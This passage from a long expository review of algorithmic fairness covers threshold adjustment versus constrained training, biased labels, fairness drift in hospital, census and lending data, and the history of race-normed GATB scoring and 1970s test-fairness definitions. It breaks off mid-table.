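Cruz and Hardt used the five census tasks and a US survey of medical care. They combined four ordinary types of model (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods. Two of the methods correct the data: fair representations, and a "correlation remover", which strips out correlations between the features and the protected attribute. The other three constrain training: two versions of the reductions approach, and FairGBM, which builds constraints into gradient boosting.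 Not every combination was possible, which left 20 setups, including the four ordinary models on their own.

They trained each pairing 50 times with different settings, so each dataset had 1,000 models. They ran the census tasks once with four racial groups and once with only white and Black people. With the medical survey, that made 11,000 models. They measured unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups in either true positive or false positive rate.

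According to Cruz and Hardt, earlier comparisons made two mistakes. Researchers usually set thresholds to make error rates exactly equal, while the other methods made them only roughly equal and so kept more accuracy. Researchers also gave the other methods different underlying models, so a method could score higher just because its model was better.

Cruz and Hardt dealt with the first problem by writing a program that finds the best thresholds for any chosen tolerance. For the second, they used a step they call unprocessing, which keeps a constrained model's scores but chooses a new threshold for each group to maximise accuracy alone. Suppose a constrained model is 78% accurate with a gap of 5 points, and an ordinary model is 80% accurate with a gap of 30 points, so neither is better on both counts. If unprocessing raises the constrained model's accuracy only to 79%, the ordinary model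 has the better scores. The researcher can then adjust the ordinary model's thresholds until its gap is also 5 points, and compare it with the original constrained model.

For each dataset, the researchers unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate one, ignoring fairness. They then adjusted that model's thresholds to meet a range of fairness tolerances and compared the results with the other models on new data.

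| Approach | Accuracy for a given gap | Time to train |
|---|---|---|
| Data correction | Worst; fair representations could reach small gaps, but at a steep cost in accuracy | Same order of magnitude as an ordinary model |
| Constrained training | Better; the main version of the reductions approach and FairGBM did best | 10 to 100 times longer for reductions, slightly longer for FairGBM |
| Threshold adjustment of the most accurate model | Matched or beat every other model, within the margin of error | Slightly longer than an ordinary model |

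This held on all six datasets, and with two groups as well as four.

On some tasks, though, the most accurate model used a fairness method. For commuting and employment, it was gradient boosting with the correlation remover, and for changes of address, it was gradient boosting with the reductions approach. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may gain accuracy from their extra computing time. Their results therefore support adjusting thresholds as the last step, but don't rule out that fairness methods can help a developer find good scores.

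### Why threshold adjustment is hard to beat

Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting its thresholds gives close to the best possible model with equal error rates. Gradient boosting probably produces such scores on large tabular datasets. Other researchers have constructed cases in which threshold adjustment does badly, but Cruz and Hardt found no such case among their 11,000 models.

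When Cruz and Hardt used unprocessing to remove the fairness condition from the constrained models, the models had about the same accuracy and the same gaps as ordinary ones. So constrained training had mostly moved the cut-offs, with little effect on the quality of the scores. This fits the earlier calculation, in which reweighing the hypothetical firm's records had the same effect as using different cut-offs for the two groups.

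The study covers only tabular data and one family of fairness definitions, those based on equal error rates. The medical survey, with 49,075 records, gave much less certain results than the census tasks, and Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that scores may be further from the best possible when data are scarce. Some tests were also easy. With only two racial groups, the most accurate models for predicting employment and changes of address had gaps of less than 1 point before correction.

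Both data-correction methods they tested alter the features. They did not test reweighing, resampling or massaging, so the poor result for "data correction" doesn't apply to those methods. This is a common gap in the research. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) write in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* that data correction has received less attention than the other approaches and lacks standard evaluation tools.

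### Testing on biased labels

The most important limit of Cruz and Hardt's work is that it treats the recorded labels as correct. This is reasonable for a census, where the label is a fact such as whether someone has a job. In hiring records, the label may be a prejudiced manager's decision, and correcting such labels is one of the main purposes of data correction.

If the test labels have the same bias as the training labels, removing that bias will lower measured accuracy. In the earlier example, group A has 540 people and group B has 360, and the right rule accepts people in group A who have a degree and people in group B who have an apprenticeship. Suppose managers marked a random half of the suitable people in group B as unsuitable. The table shows how three models score against the managers' records and against people's true suitability. It uses the same gap measure as Cruz and Hardt.

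| Model | Accuracy / gap on the records | Accuracy / gap in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Right rule for A, reject all of B | 70% / 67 points | 60% / 67 points |
| Right rule for both groups | 63% / 11 points | 67% / 0 points |
| Right rule for A, but reject a random sixth of B's apprentices | 64% / 11 points | 66% / 11 points |

The third model is less accurate and less fair than the right rule. When measured against the records, however, it looks slightly better, because its accuracy is higher and its gap is the same. A developer relying on a benchmark built on these records would choose the wrong model.

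To test for this problem, researchers need a dataset with two sets of labels, and few exist. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used one with 856 school pupils that included both people's guesses about how well each pupil would do and the pupils' actual results. They trained models on the guesses and scored them against both sets of labels. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses, as in most benchmarks, but more accurate when scored against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased guesses did worse on the actual results.

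A ranking based on 856 pupils may not hold for hiring or lending, and the actual results probably contain some bias too. But the finding is consistent with Blum and Stangl's theorem that a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate when the records are biased.

A correction can also look fairer than it is. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) cites a test by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling hiring data appeared to achieve equal rates, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers measured the result with data from an audit study.

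Sharma and Deshpande showed that a different cut-off can completely undo some kinds of label bias, so none of this counts against threshold adjustment in particular. But nobody can choose that cut-off, or confirm that it worked, from the biased labels alone.

### Later comparisons on tables

Most recent experiments on tabular data don't show that constrained training generally gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The belief that it does has persisted despite Cruz and Hardt's study, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes constrained training as typically the best option.

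*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) presents a method that learns a correction to an existing model's predictions. On three standard datasets, the method achieved almost the same trade-off as adversarial training. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tries to get the benefits of both approaches by training with a constraint and then adjusting the outputs. The results usually fell between those of the two methods used separately.

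*Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) compared post-processing with neural networks trained with a fairness penalty, and the ranking depended on the dataset. Post-processing did better on UCI Adult, the networks beat several post-processing methods on a bank marketing dataset, and the two were similar on COMPAS. On UCI Adult, the best network was much less accurate than the boosted trees that the post-processing started from. Comparing methods built on such different models is the second mistake that Cruz and Hardt described, and unprocessing would have helped separate the quality of the models from the quality of the corrections.

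Threshold adjustment can also fail. Narla applied it to models in eight evaluations, covering areas such as lending, health care and education. It narrowed the gap in acceptance rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been more than 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been less than 5. The other five large gaps also narrowed when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds on data that the model had not trained on. Cruz and Hardt had always chosen thresholds on separate data, so the two studies are compatible. The widening of small gaps is a reason not to adjust a model that is already nearly fair.

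A harder case arises when a firm makes decisions without knowing each applicant's group. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao (2024) tested their own method, which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each group and adjusts the cut-off accordingly. Constrained training was sometimes more accurate in their experiments, but in most cases it could not make the gaps as small. Cruz and Hardt's result therefore may not fully hold without group data.

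### Images and text

Large neural networks are prone to overfitting a fairness constraint, but models trained on tabular data can also overfit one. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a decision tree on UCI Adult using the reductions approach with default settings. The gap in true positive rates between groups was 0 on the training data but 8.8 percentage points on new people. When they chose thresholds on separate data, the gap on new people was 1.1 points. Accuracy was 81% in both cases.

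OxonFair is the researchers' tool for setting group thresholds. When images come with no record of a person's group, it predicts the group from the photograph. The researchers tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by training models to recognise attributes such as blond hair. The results here are for attributes that depend on gender.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates, men and women |
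|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 26.4 points |
| Adversarial training | 86.1% | 25.0 points |
| Separate classifiers for men and women on shared features | 85.6% | 6.5 points |
| Group thresholds | 85.8% | 3.9 points |

The results for text were less clear. For hate speech on Twitter, group thresholds cut the gap between male and female users from 21.4 to 8.5 points, and a penalty during training cut it to 13.2. Two kinds of data correction helped less: swapping gendered words cut the gap to 16.0, and rebalancing the groups cut it to 19.1. On a set of online comments with religion as the protected attribute, the same two corrections widened the gap from 7.3 points to 9.0 and 9.7. Thresholds reduced it to between 2.4 and 4.8 points, depending on which measure of accuracy the researchers chose to protect, and penalties reduced it to between 3.7 and 4.6. Delaney and colleagues attribute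 the weaker results on text to a shortage of positive examples.

Xian and Zhao's text experiment used 393,423 short biographies, and a language model had to identify which of 28 occupations each person had. Post-processing again achieved smaller gaps between men and women than constrained training did.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 methods on three image datasets and found that data correction did best and post-processing worst. This result and Cruz and Hardt's can both be right, because the two studies share almost no methods. The post-processing methods in the image study altered the input images and did not set group thresholds. Its data corrections were forms of resampling and reweighting, which Cruz and Hardt had not tested. The image study's results are the best evidence here that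 future comparisons should include simple reweighting and resampling.

A narrow gap between groups on image tasks may also result from levelling down, in which performance gets worse for every group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites a computer vision study in which the corrections achieved fairness this way, and another in which correcting for one protected attribute increased bias on others.

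### Why the rankings change

Part of the instability comes from what researchers measure. Defrance and colleagues compared ten methods on the census task about health insurance, using Cruz and Hardt's program for threshold adjustment. They first judged the methods on yes-or-no decisions. Under a strict limit, no group defined by sex, age or race could have an acceptance rate more than 10% above or below the average. Only threshold adjustment and the reductions approach met this limit. Threshold adjustment had an accuracy of 77.5% and the reductions approach 49.6%, compared with 78.8% for an uncorrected model.

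They also measured how often a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Threshold adjustment reduced this rate from 81.2% to below 70%, while a penalty method did not lower it. Threshold adjustment is designed for yes-or-no decisions, not for preserving a useful ranking. It suits a firm that accepts or rejects people automatically, but a penalty method may be better for a doctor or judge who wants to see the score.

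The definition of fairness matters too. Suppose a calibrated model gives everyone in group A a score of 0.9 or 0.1, and everyone in group B a score of 0.6 or 0.1. With a threshold of 1/2, 90% of the people accepted from group A are suitable, compared with 60% from group B. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) studied how to make these shares equal, along with the shares of suitable people among those rejected. Thresholds alone generally cannot do this. Their solution needs only the scores and each person's group, but it sometimes combines a threshold with random selection.

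Results also depend partly on chance. A 2019 comparison led by Sorelle Friedler, which Narla summarises, found that results were sensitive to how researchers divided the data into training and test sets. A small lead on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

### Computing time

Cruz and Hardt's experiments took 20,526 hours of processor time. Half of the models took 10.3 minutes or less, but the average was 112 minutes because a few methods, including the reductions approach, were much slower. Finding the best thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were ready.

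This advantage can disappear when there are many groups. OxonFair tries combinations of cut-offs, so 100 possible cut-offs per group would give 10,000 combinations for two groups and 10 billion for five. In Delaney and colleagues' test on UCI Adult with two groups, OxonFair took less than a second, including training, and the reductions approach took 20 seconds. With five groups, they took 44 and 47 seconds, respectively. Cruz and Hardt's program avoids this kind of search.

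*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined GitHub projects that use fairness toolkits. Data correction was the most common approach, used in 37.9% of the projects, while only 17.2% used any form of post-processing. Developers don't seem to have chosen their approach based on speed or benchmark results.

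## Does a correction keep working as the population changes?

A firm that corrects its hiring model this year may still be using it in five years, when different people are applying. The model may no longer meet the firm's standard of fairness by then, even if that standard stays the same. Two large studies followed models for years after training, and their results suggest opposite conclusions.

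### Ten years of operations on veterans

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1,739,666 operations on US veterans. They trained models on records from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Nobody had corrected these models for fairness, so the study shows how gaps between groups change without a correction and is only indirect evidence of how long a correction might last.

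Each model flagged patients whose predicted risk was above a cut-off, such as 8.8% for readmission. On the 2013 test data, accuracy was 9 to 12.5 points higher for women than for men. Complications were rarer among women, and the models raised fewer false alarms about them. But they missed a larger share of the women who had complications. For readmission, the true positive rate was 14 points lower for women than for men, and for pneumonia it was 18 points lower.

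Over the next ten years, the accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three outcomes. Davis and colleagues also tested a second version of each model, which they recalibrated whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from actual outcomes across all patients.

| Outcome | Accuracy gap in 2013 | Number of updates | Effect of updating on the widening gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 9.6 points | 6 | Brought it back to nearly its original size |
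| Death | 12.5 points | 2 | Slowed the widening but did not stop it |
| Pneumonia | 9.0 points | 4 | No detectable effect |

The results by race were more mixed. For pneumonia, accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white patients, and updating the model improved accuracy for both groups but didn't close the gap that had opened. For readmission, the racial gaps stayed about the same even though the model got worse overall. Calibration gaps between Black and white patients were mostly stable for all three outcomes, with or without updating.

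Different fairness measures sometimes led to opposite conclusions. In the original pneumonia model, the accuracy gap between women and men widened while the calibration gap narrowed, but only because predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women. Updating the model then restored the calibration gap because it helped men more. Davis and colleagues think men benefited more because they had 91% of the operations and so dominated any update aimed at the whole population. A hospital that tracked only the calibration gap would have wrongly concluded that the original model was becoming fairer and that updating it made it less fair.

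Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They tested many trends without adjusting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual.

### Five years of census data

Ding and colleagues found much more stability in their census data. They trained models on the 2014 survey to predict who earned more than $50,000, and tested them on each year's data up to 2018. One model had no correction, and the others aimed at demographic parity through fair representations, the reductions approach or threshold adjustment. All of them lost some accuracy over time, but the gaps in acceptance rates stayed almost constant, so a model that satisfied demographic parity in 2014 still satisfied it in 2018. The gaps were also stable on the other four census tasks.

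The stable result is less impressive for fair representations. That method had narrowed the gap by only about 1 point in the national comparison, so the stability probably means that the gap remained wide.

### Why the two studies disagree

One possible explanation is that demographic parity does not depend on outcomes. If a degree becomes less valuable in the job market, a model trained in 2014 will make more mistakes about people with degrees. But it will still accept the same people, so its acceptance rates won't change and demographic parity will hold.

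This is true but cannot be the full explanation. Ding and colleagues repeated the income test with equal opportunity, which does depend on outcomes, and found it just as stable.

There is also a common kind of drift in which demographic parity is the more fragile standard. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, considered what happens when the base rates of groups change but suitable people in each group still look like suitable people did before, and likewise for unsuitable people. A disease might become more common in one group, for example, without any change in its symptoms. A fixed model then keeps the same true and false positive rates in each group, so equalized odds and equal opportunity carry over exactly. But its acceptance rates change, because

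acceptance rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The earlier hiring model accepts 38% of each group. In group B, it accepts all suitable people and 22.5% of unsuitable ones. If a new training college raises the share of suitable people in group B from 20% to 40%, the model will accept 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 22.5% = 53.5% of the group. It will still accept 38% of group A, so the acceptance rates will differ by 15.5 points. Asiaee and Aryan proved that a useful model can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change only if the base rates of the two groups move in a particular ratio. Here, the base rate of group A would have to rise by about 20.4 points at the same time.

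The veterans' data don't fit this pattern. If only the base rates had changed, the original models would have kept the same false positive rates for women and for men, but these rates drifted in all three models. The patients' records had changed too. For example, 5.9% of the operations in 2013 were on patients with complicated high blood pressure, compared with 10.5% in the following decade, while the readmission rate fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. A model trained in 2013 may have overestimated the risk for patients with the newer records.

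The results probably disagree because the census population changed less. The census test covered a short period, while the veterans' study covered a decade that included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the rates of all three outcomes were unusual. Ding and colleagues' comparison between states also suggests that the stability came from the population rather than the correction, since the same kind of correction that kept working from 2014 to 2018 often failed when they moved a model from one state to another.

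### A market that moves while the values stand still

Fairness can also change when a model's outputs are frozen. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the assessor estimates each home's value to set its property tax, and normally keeps the estimate for three years. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, measured how far these values favoured expensive homes. In the southern suburbs in 2017, the ratio of assessed value to sale price was about 37% lower for a home that sold for 2.7 times as much as another. While the 2017 values were still in force, the gap shrank to about 32% because prices were rising faster in the cheaper neighbourhoods.

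The county then introduced a more flexible model with better data. In Chicago in 2021, the new model removed about half of the disparity, although this estimate is on the edge of statistical significance in Liu's preferred tests. In the southern suburbs in 2023, it had no detectable effect. Changes in the market had already removed part of the disparity there. Price growth then stalled in the neighbourhoods where it had been fastest, so the new values there were too high. In Chicago, where prices in such neighbourhoods kept rising, the same model set their values too low.

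Someone who had evaluated only one of these areas might have credited or blamed the model for what the housing market did.

### When a correction changes the population

The population changes discussed so far had causes unrelated to the correction. But a correction also affects who gets a loan or a job, and this affects what applicants' records look like the next time they apply.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with a simple model of lending. A bank profits if a borrower repays and loses money if the borrower defaults. The borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. If a person repays with probability p, the expected change in their score is

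p × gain from repaying − (1 − p) × loss from defaulting

Suppose the bank earns 1 unit from each repaid loan and loses 4 from each default. It breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying. Repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 100, so borrowers break even at 67%. Between 67% and 80%, loans lose the bank money on average but raise borrowers' scores on average. Below 67%, they lose the bank money and lower borrowers' scores on average.

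Suppose group B has 100 people. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. A loan changes their scores by an average of +35, +12.5 and −25 points, respectively. The table shows how the whole group's average score changes if the bank lends to the safest borrowers first.

| Share of group B that gets a loan | Average change in group B's score |
|---|---|
| 20% (the most profitable choice) | +7.0 |
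| 50% | +10.8 |
| 70% | +5.8 |
| 95% | −0.5 |

The effect of demographic parity on group B depends on the makeup of group A. Suppose group A is nine times as large as group B, and each of its members has either a 90% or a 50% chance of repaying. The most profitable way to equalise the lending rates is to lend to everyone in group A with a 90% chance, and to the same share of group B. If that share is 50%, the constraint helps group B. If it is 70%, group B still improves, but less than it would have without the constraint. If it is 95%, the constraint harms group B by lowering its average score.

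Equal opportunity can also lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Liu and colleagues found settings where it avoids a decline that demographic parity would cause. But it isn't always more cautious than demographic parity. For example, if 70% of group A are good risks, the bank would lend to about 75% of group B under equal opportunity.

In this model, the unconstrained bank never causes a decline as long as its break-even point is higher than the borrowers'. This result assumes that the bank knows how likely people are to repay, so it is not a general argument against constraints. If the bank underestimates how likely group B is to repay, it lends them too little, and a constraint that makes it lend more is less likely to do harm. The model also assumes that a rejection leaves a person's score unchanged, and it covers only one round of lending.

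The results can look better over many rounds. In *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, a 2019 study of credit scores by race, equal opportunity led both groups to a good long-run outcome. Demographic parity did too, but only after temporarily harming the advantaged group. The best policy depended on the task and on where the groups started.

A fairer policy can even turn out better for the lender. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) compared policies that gave different weights to fairness, judging each on the population it would create. On the original data, more fairness always left the lender worse off. After the population responded, a policy with a very small weight on fairness could be worse for the lender than one with a larger weight, and no fairer.

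If the fairness rule never lowers any group's acceptance rate, this happens when a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point is a better prospect after a loan than after a rejection. That condition is plausible in the example above, where borrowers at the break-even point gain 20 points on average. If the rule can also reduce lending to the advantaged group, the lender must gain more on one group than it loses on the other.

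However, Valdrighi and colleagues warn that the improvement can be misleading if the lender measures its success by accuracy. A person with a 50% chance of repaying is hard to classify. If a bad loan reduces that chance to 10%, the borrower is worse off but the lender's accuracy goes up, because a model that rejects them next time will be right 90% of the time.

### Monitoring each group

The most basic remedy is to keep measuring the gaps. To do this, the organisation needs to record which group each person belongs to, learn people's true outcomes reasonably soon and choose which gap matters most. It also needs enough people in each group. Even in the veterans' study, women had only about 3,700 operations per quarter, and fewer than 40 of these ended in death.

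Changes in a model's performance are also hard to interpret. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. At first, about one in 19 flagged patients was a true case. In February 2021 the rate suddenly fell to one in 136 because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader range of patients. In the original population, it was still about one in 22.

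For another model there, the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions may have started to fall. This could mean the model was getting worse, or the hospital was getting better at preventing readmissions. If staff act on a warning and prevent the readmission, the warning will look like a false alarm in the data. So a gap between groups could appear because the hospital helped one group more effectively than the other.

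New York City requires an annual bias audit of hiring algorithms, but the disparity in Cook County's southern suburbs shrank by nearly a fifth within a single three-year cycle. Liu argues that auditors should act in response to market changes instead of on a fixed schedule. In housing, they would act when cheap and expensive homes were rising in price at different rates.

When outcomes arrive late, Asiaee and Aryan's formula offers a way to estimate what has changed. If the firm sees its model accept 53.5% of group B and trusts the old true and false positive rates of 100% and 22.5%, it can calculate the new base rate:

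(0.535 − 0.225)/(1 − 0.225) = 40%

Their method uses estimates like this to correct the scores and choose new thresholds that restore demographic parity, without new labels. But if more members of group B pass only because they have learned what raises their scores, the estimate of how many are suitable will wrongly rise.

### Retraining

People who retrain a model on newer data about the population assume that the model should learn the new labels. Motta, Li and colleagues, in *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, illustrated the danger of this assumption with 2,000 invented loan applicants. At first, income alone determined who got a loan, and income was unrelated to age. The researchers then made older people poorer on average and made approval depend on being young as well as on income.

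| Model | Accuracy | Approval rate, older / younger |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before the change | 100% | 58% / 52% |
| Original model, after the change | 92% | 36% / 72% |
| Retrained for accuracy | 100% | 25% / 79% |
| Retrained for equal approval rates | 72% | 45% / 44% |

Retraining for accuracy widened the gap because the model learned the new preference for younger people. Retraining for equal rates nearly closed the gap but made the model much less accurate. The example is deliberately extreme, and it measures accuracy against labels that may themselves be unfair. It still shows that a developer who corrected the original model has to apply the correction again at every update.

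Updating each group separately can prevent the largest group from dominating. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tested credit models over several years that included a simulated recession. The racial gap in acceptance rates varied between about 1 and 3 points, and the gap in true positive rates between about 1 and 8. Recalibrating by group reduced the gap in acceptance rates by an average of 2.6 points without making the models worse at ranking borrowers. This approach needs enough recent outcomes from every group, and these are often hardest to get for the smallest groups.

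### Preparing for change in advance

Robust training tries to produce a model that will stay fair without updates. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, start from a simple limit:

later gap ≤ current gap + change in group A's average score + change in group B's average score

Nobody knows the future data, so the method simulates a change in the population by slightly altering the model's parameters. At each training step, it looks for the small alteration that would move a group's average score the most, and penalises the model for that movement. It adds this to the usual penalty for the current gap.

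Jiang and colleagues trained models on census income data from 2016 and tested them on data from 2018. The gap in acceptance rates between men and women was 3.3 percentage points after ordinary training, 2.1 with an ordinary fairness penalty and 1.4 with the robust method. Accuracy was between 77% and 78% in all three cases.

The robust method assumes that the change will be small. When the researchers created a mild artificial shift in the UCI Adult data, it left a gap of 0.4 points, compared with 0.8 for adversarial training. Under the strongest shift, its gap was 1.8 points, compared with 1.3 for adversarial training. Adversarial training also left a smaller gap when the researchers moved an income model from Michigan to California, but it was less accurate.

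Anticipatory correction tries to predict the change instead. Almuzaini, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *ABCinML*, adapted Kamiran and Calders' reweighing formula, which sets weights from the share of records in each combination of group and label. They forecast these shares for the next period by averaging recent ones, calculated a second set of weights from the forecast, and mixed the two:

new weight = α × current weight + (1 − α) × forecast weight

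If hired members of group B have a current weight of 1.9 and a forecast weight of 1.5, then α = 0.9 gives them a weight of 1.86. The method requires predicting only how common each combination will be, not what individual applicants will look like.

The table shows the average gap in positive predictions between groups, in percentage points. The first dataset is about donations to school projects in richer and poorer areas, and the second is about toxic online comments that mention gender.

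| Data | No correction | Corrected once | Retrained and corrected each period | Anticipatory correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School funding | 30.9 | 15.3 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Online comments | 12.1 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Census income in California, by race | 10.7 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 5.8 |

On the first two datasets, most of the improvement over a single correction came from repeating it, and the forecast added less. On the census data, repeating the correction hardly helped, which fits Ding and colleagues' finding that little changed between 2014 and 2018. The forecast helped more in avoiding bad months. In the worst month for school funding, the gap was 18 points with anticipatory correction, 26 after a single correction and 35 with repeated correction.

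The results in the last column also somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Almuzaini and colleagues reported results for the value of α that gave the smallest gap on each dataset, and a developer would have to choose α beforehand. On the school funding data, relying entirely on the forecast left a gap of 10.7 points, which is larger than the gap from repeating the correction without any forecast. An average of past periods will also always lag behind a steady trend. If group B's share of applicants goes from 40% to 42% to 44%, the average predicts 42% for the next period, but the share would be 46% if the trend continued.

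## What has happened to past corrections when ideas of fairness changed?

Retraining and forecasting can keep a correction working while the population changes, provided that people still agree on what the correction is for. Norm drift, in which one generation comes to see as unfair what the previous one considered fair, removes that agreement. It is the usual reason for expecting fixed corrections to age badly, but it only partly explains the documented cases. An organisation may abandon a correction because researchers have learned something new or because people's values have changed, but it may also do so because someone with different values has taken charge, even if nobody has changed their mind.

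### Ranking job seekers within racial groups

State employment offices in the US refer job seekers to employers with vacancies. Many offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which measures cognitive, perceptual and motor skills, to help choose whom to refer. In 1981 the US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, began encouraging them to use the test for every kind of job and to refer the highest scorers first. Black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below, according to Gottfredson's 1994 article *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*. Gottfredson opposed the race-based score adjustments that the Service introduced next.

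The Service converted each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group, which was Black, Hispanic or "other". *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of a 1989 National Academies report on the test, gives an example from one family of jobs. A Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a 70 and had the same claim to a referral. In another job family, a raw score of 300 became 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else.

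Within-group scoring is a form of threshold adjustment that aims at demographic parity. Referring everyone above the 80th percentile has the same effect as setting a separate raw cut-off for each group, and 20% of each group passes if the applicants resemble the people used to calculate the percentiles.

Before the method existed, employment offices were already referring minority applicants in proportion to their share of the local pool when they used unvalidated tests, according to a 1991 notice reprinted in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Bulletin 99-20* (1999). The Service also had a practical motive. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1971 that an employer whose test screened out one race more than another must show that the test was related to the job, and Gottfredson writes that the Service expected such a wide gap in scores to scare employers away.

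About 30 states used the system, some in only one office. Few people outside those offices understood it. Employers received the percentiles without being told which group an applicant belonged to. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a hostile magazine article, pointed out that a handout told applicants that a score of 50 meant they had beaten 49% of test-takers nationwide. The National Academies, which favoured adjusting the scores, also called it deceptive to give applicants these percentiles without explaining them.

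In 1986 William Bradford Reynolds, who ran the Justice Department's civil rights division, challenged the method as intentional racial discrimination. The Labor Department agreed not to extend it until the National Academy of Sciences had studied the test.

This challenge is the clearest example of a change in who held power. From the late 1960s to 1981, the Justice Department routinely asked courts to order numerical hiring goals. It took a sharply different view of the law when a new administration arrived that year, according to the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*, another chapter of the 1989 report. After a 1984 Supreme Court ruling, it asked about 50 states, counties and cities to drop goals that had resulted from its own lawsuits, as Time's *Justice Cutback on Quotas* reported. The Employment Service had chosen its scoring method in 1980, under the previous president,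 and the Labor Department kept using it under the new one, so two departments of the same government disagreed about whether the method was legal.

### One test, unfair to either group

The Academy's committee illustrated the problem with data on 91 white and 45 Black carpenters who already had jobs. The carpenters took the test, and their supervisors rated their work. The committee then chose an arbitrary passing score for the test and an arbitrary cutoff between good and poor work.

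| Result | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test, good at the job | 60 | 8 |
| Passed the test, poor at the job | 9 | 5 |
| Failed the test, good at the job | 11 | 8 |
| Failed the test, poor at the job | 11 | 24 |

An employer who sees only test results wants to know what they predict. Among the carpenters who passed, 87% of the white ones and 62% of the Black ones were good at the job. Among those who failed, the figures were 50% and 25%. A white carpenter was therefore more likely to be good at the job than a Black carpenter with the same result, so treating them equally was unfair to white applicants.

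Among good carpenters, 85% of white applicants passed the test, compared with 50% of Black applicants. Among bad carpenters, the pass rates were 45% and 17%. Judged by an applicant's chance of passing, the test was unfair to Black applicants.

Supervisors rated 78% of the white carpenters and 36% of the Black carpenters as good. Because these base rates differed, no imperfect test could have given equal results for both groups on all these comparisons. This is also why both sides in the COMPAS dispute could be right.

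Richard Seymour of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argued on behalf of people who would do the job well but fail the test. Using data on 47 jobs, he argued that the test underpredicted how well Black people would perform, and he wanted the offices to stop using the referral system. The Academy's committee replied that the test did not underpredict their performance and, if anything, slightly overpredicted it. But it accepted that able Black workers were more likely to be rejected. It attributed this to the test's weak ability to predict performance combined with Black test takers' lower average score, since low scorers of any race faced the same risk.

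All these comparisons treat the supervisors' ratings as correct. If the supervisors had underrated just three of the five Black carpenters who passed the test and got a poor rating, then 11 of the 13 Black carpenters who passed (85%) would have been good at the job, almost the same as for white carpenters. But only 58% of the good Black carpenters would have passed, so the unfairness to them would remain. The committee knew that supervisors might be biased, and gave this as one reason not to rely too heavily on studies comparing the races.

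### The fairness definitions of 1966 to 1976

By 1989 psychologists had been arguing about such comparisons for more than twenty years. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the debate to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed employment discrimination and led people to ask whether standard tests broke the law.

In 1966 Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination as giving people who were equally likely to succeed in a job unequal chances of being hired. Around the same time, Anne Cleary called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for one group. Cleary compared students' SAT scores with their grades at three colleges and found little bias of this kind. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get.

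Other psychologists objected that a test could satisfy Cleary's definition and still reject far more of the capable people in one group than in another. In the 1970s they proposed conditions on how an institution uses a test, and machine learning researchers later reinvented several of them. The table applies five definitions from that decade to the carpenters.

| Definition | Name in machine learning | White | Black |
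|---|---|---|---|
| Darlington (1971), the simplest of four: the test is unrelated to group | Demographic parity | 76% pass | 29% pass |
| Thorndike (1971): equal ratio of people who pass to people who are good at the job | None | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Cole (1973): good workers pass at equal rates | Equal opportunity | 85% | 50% |
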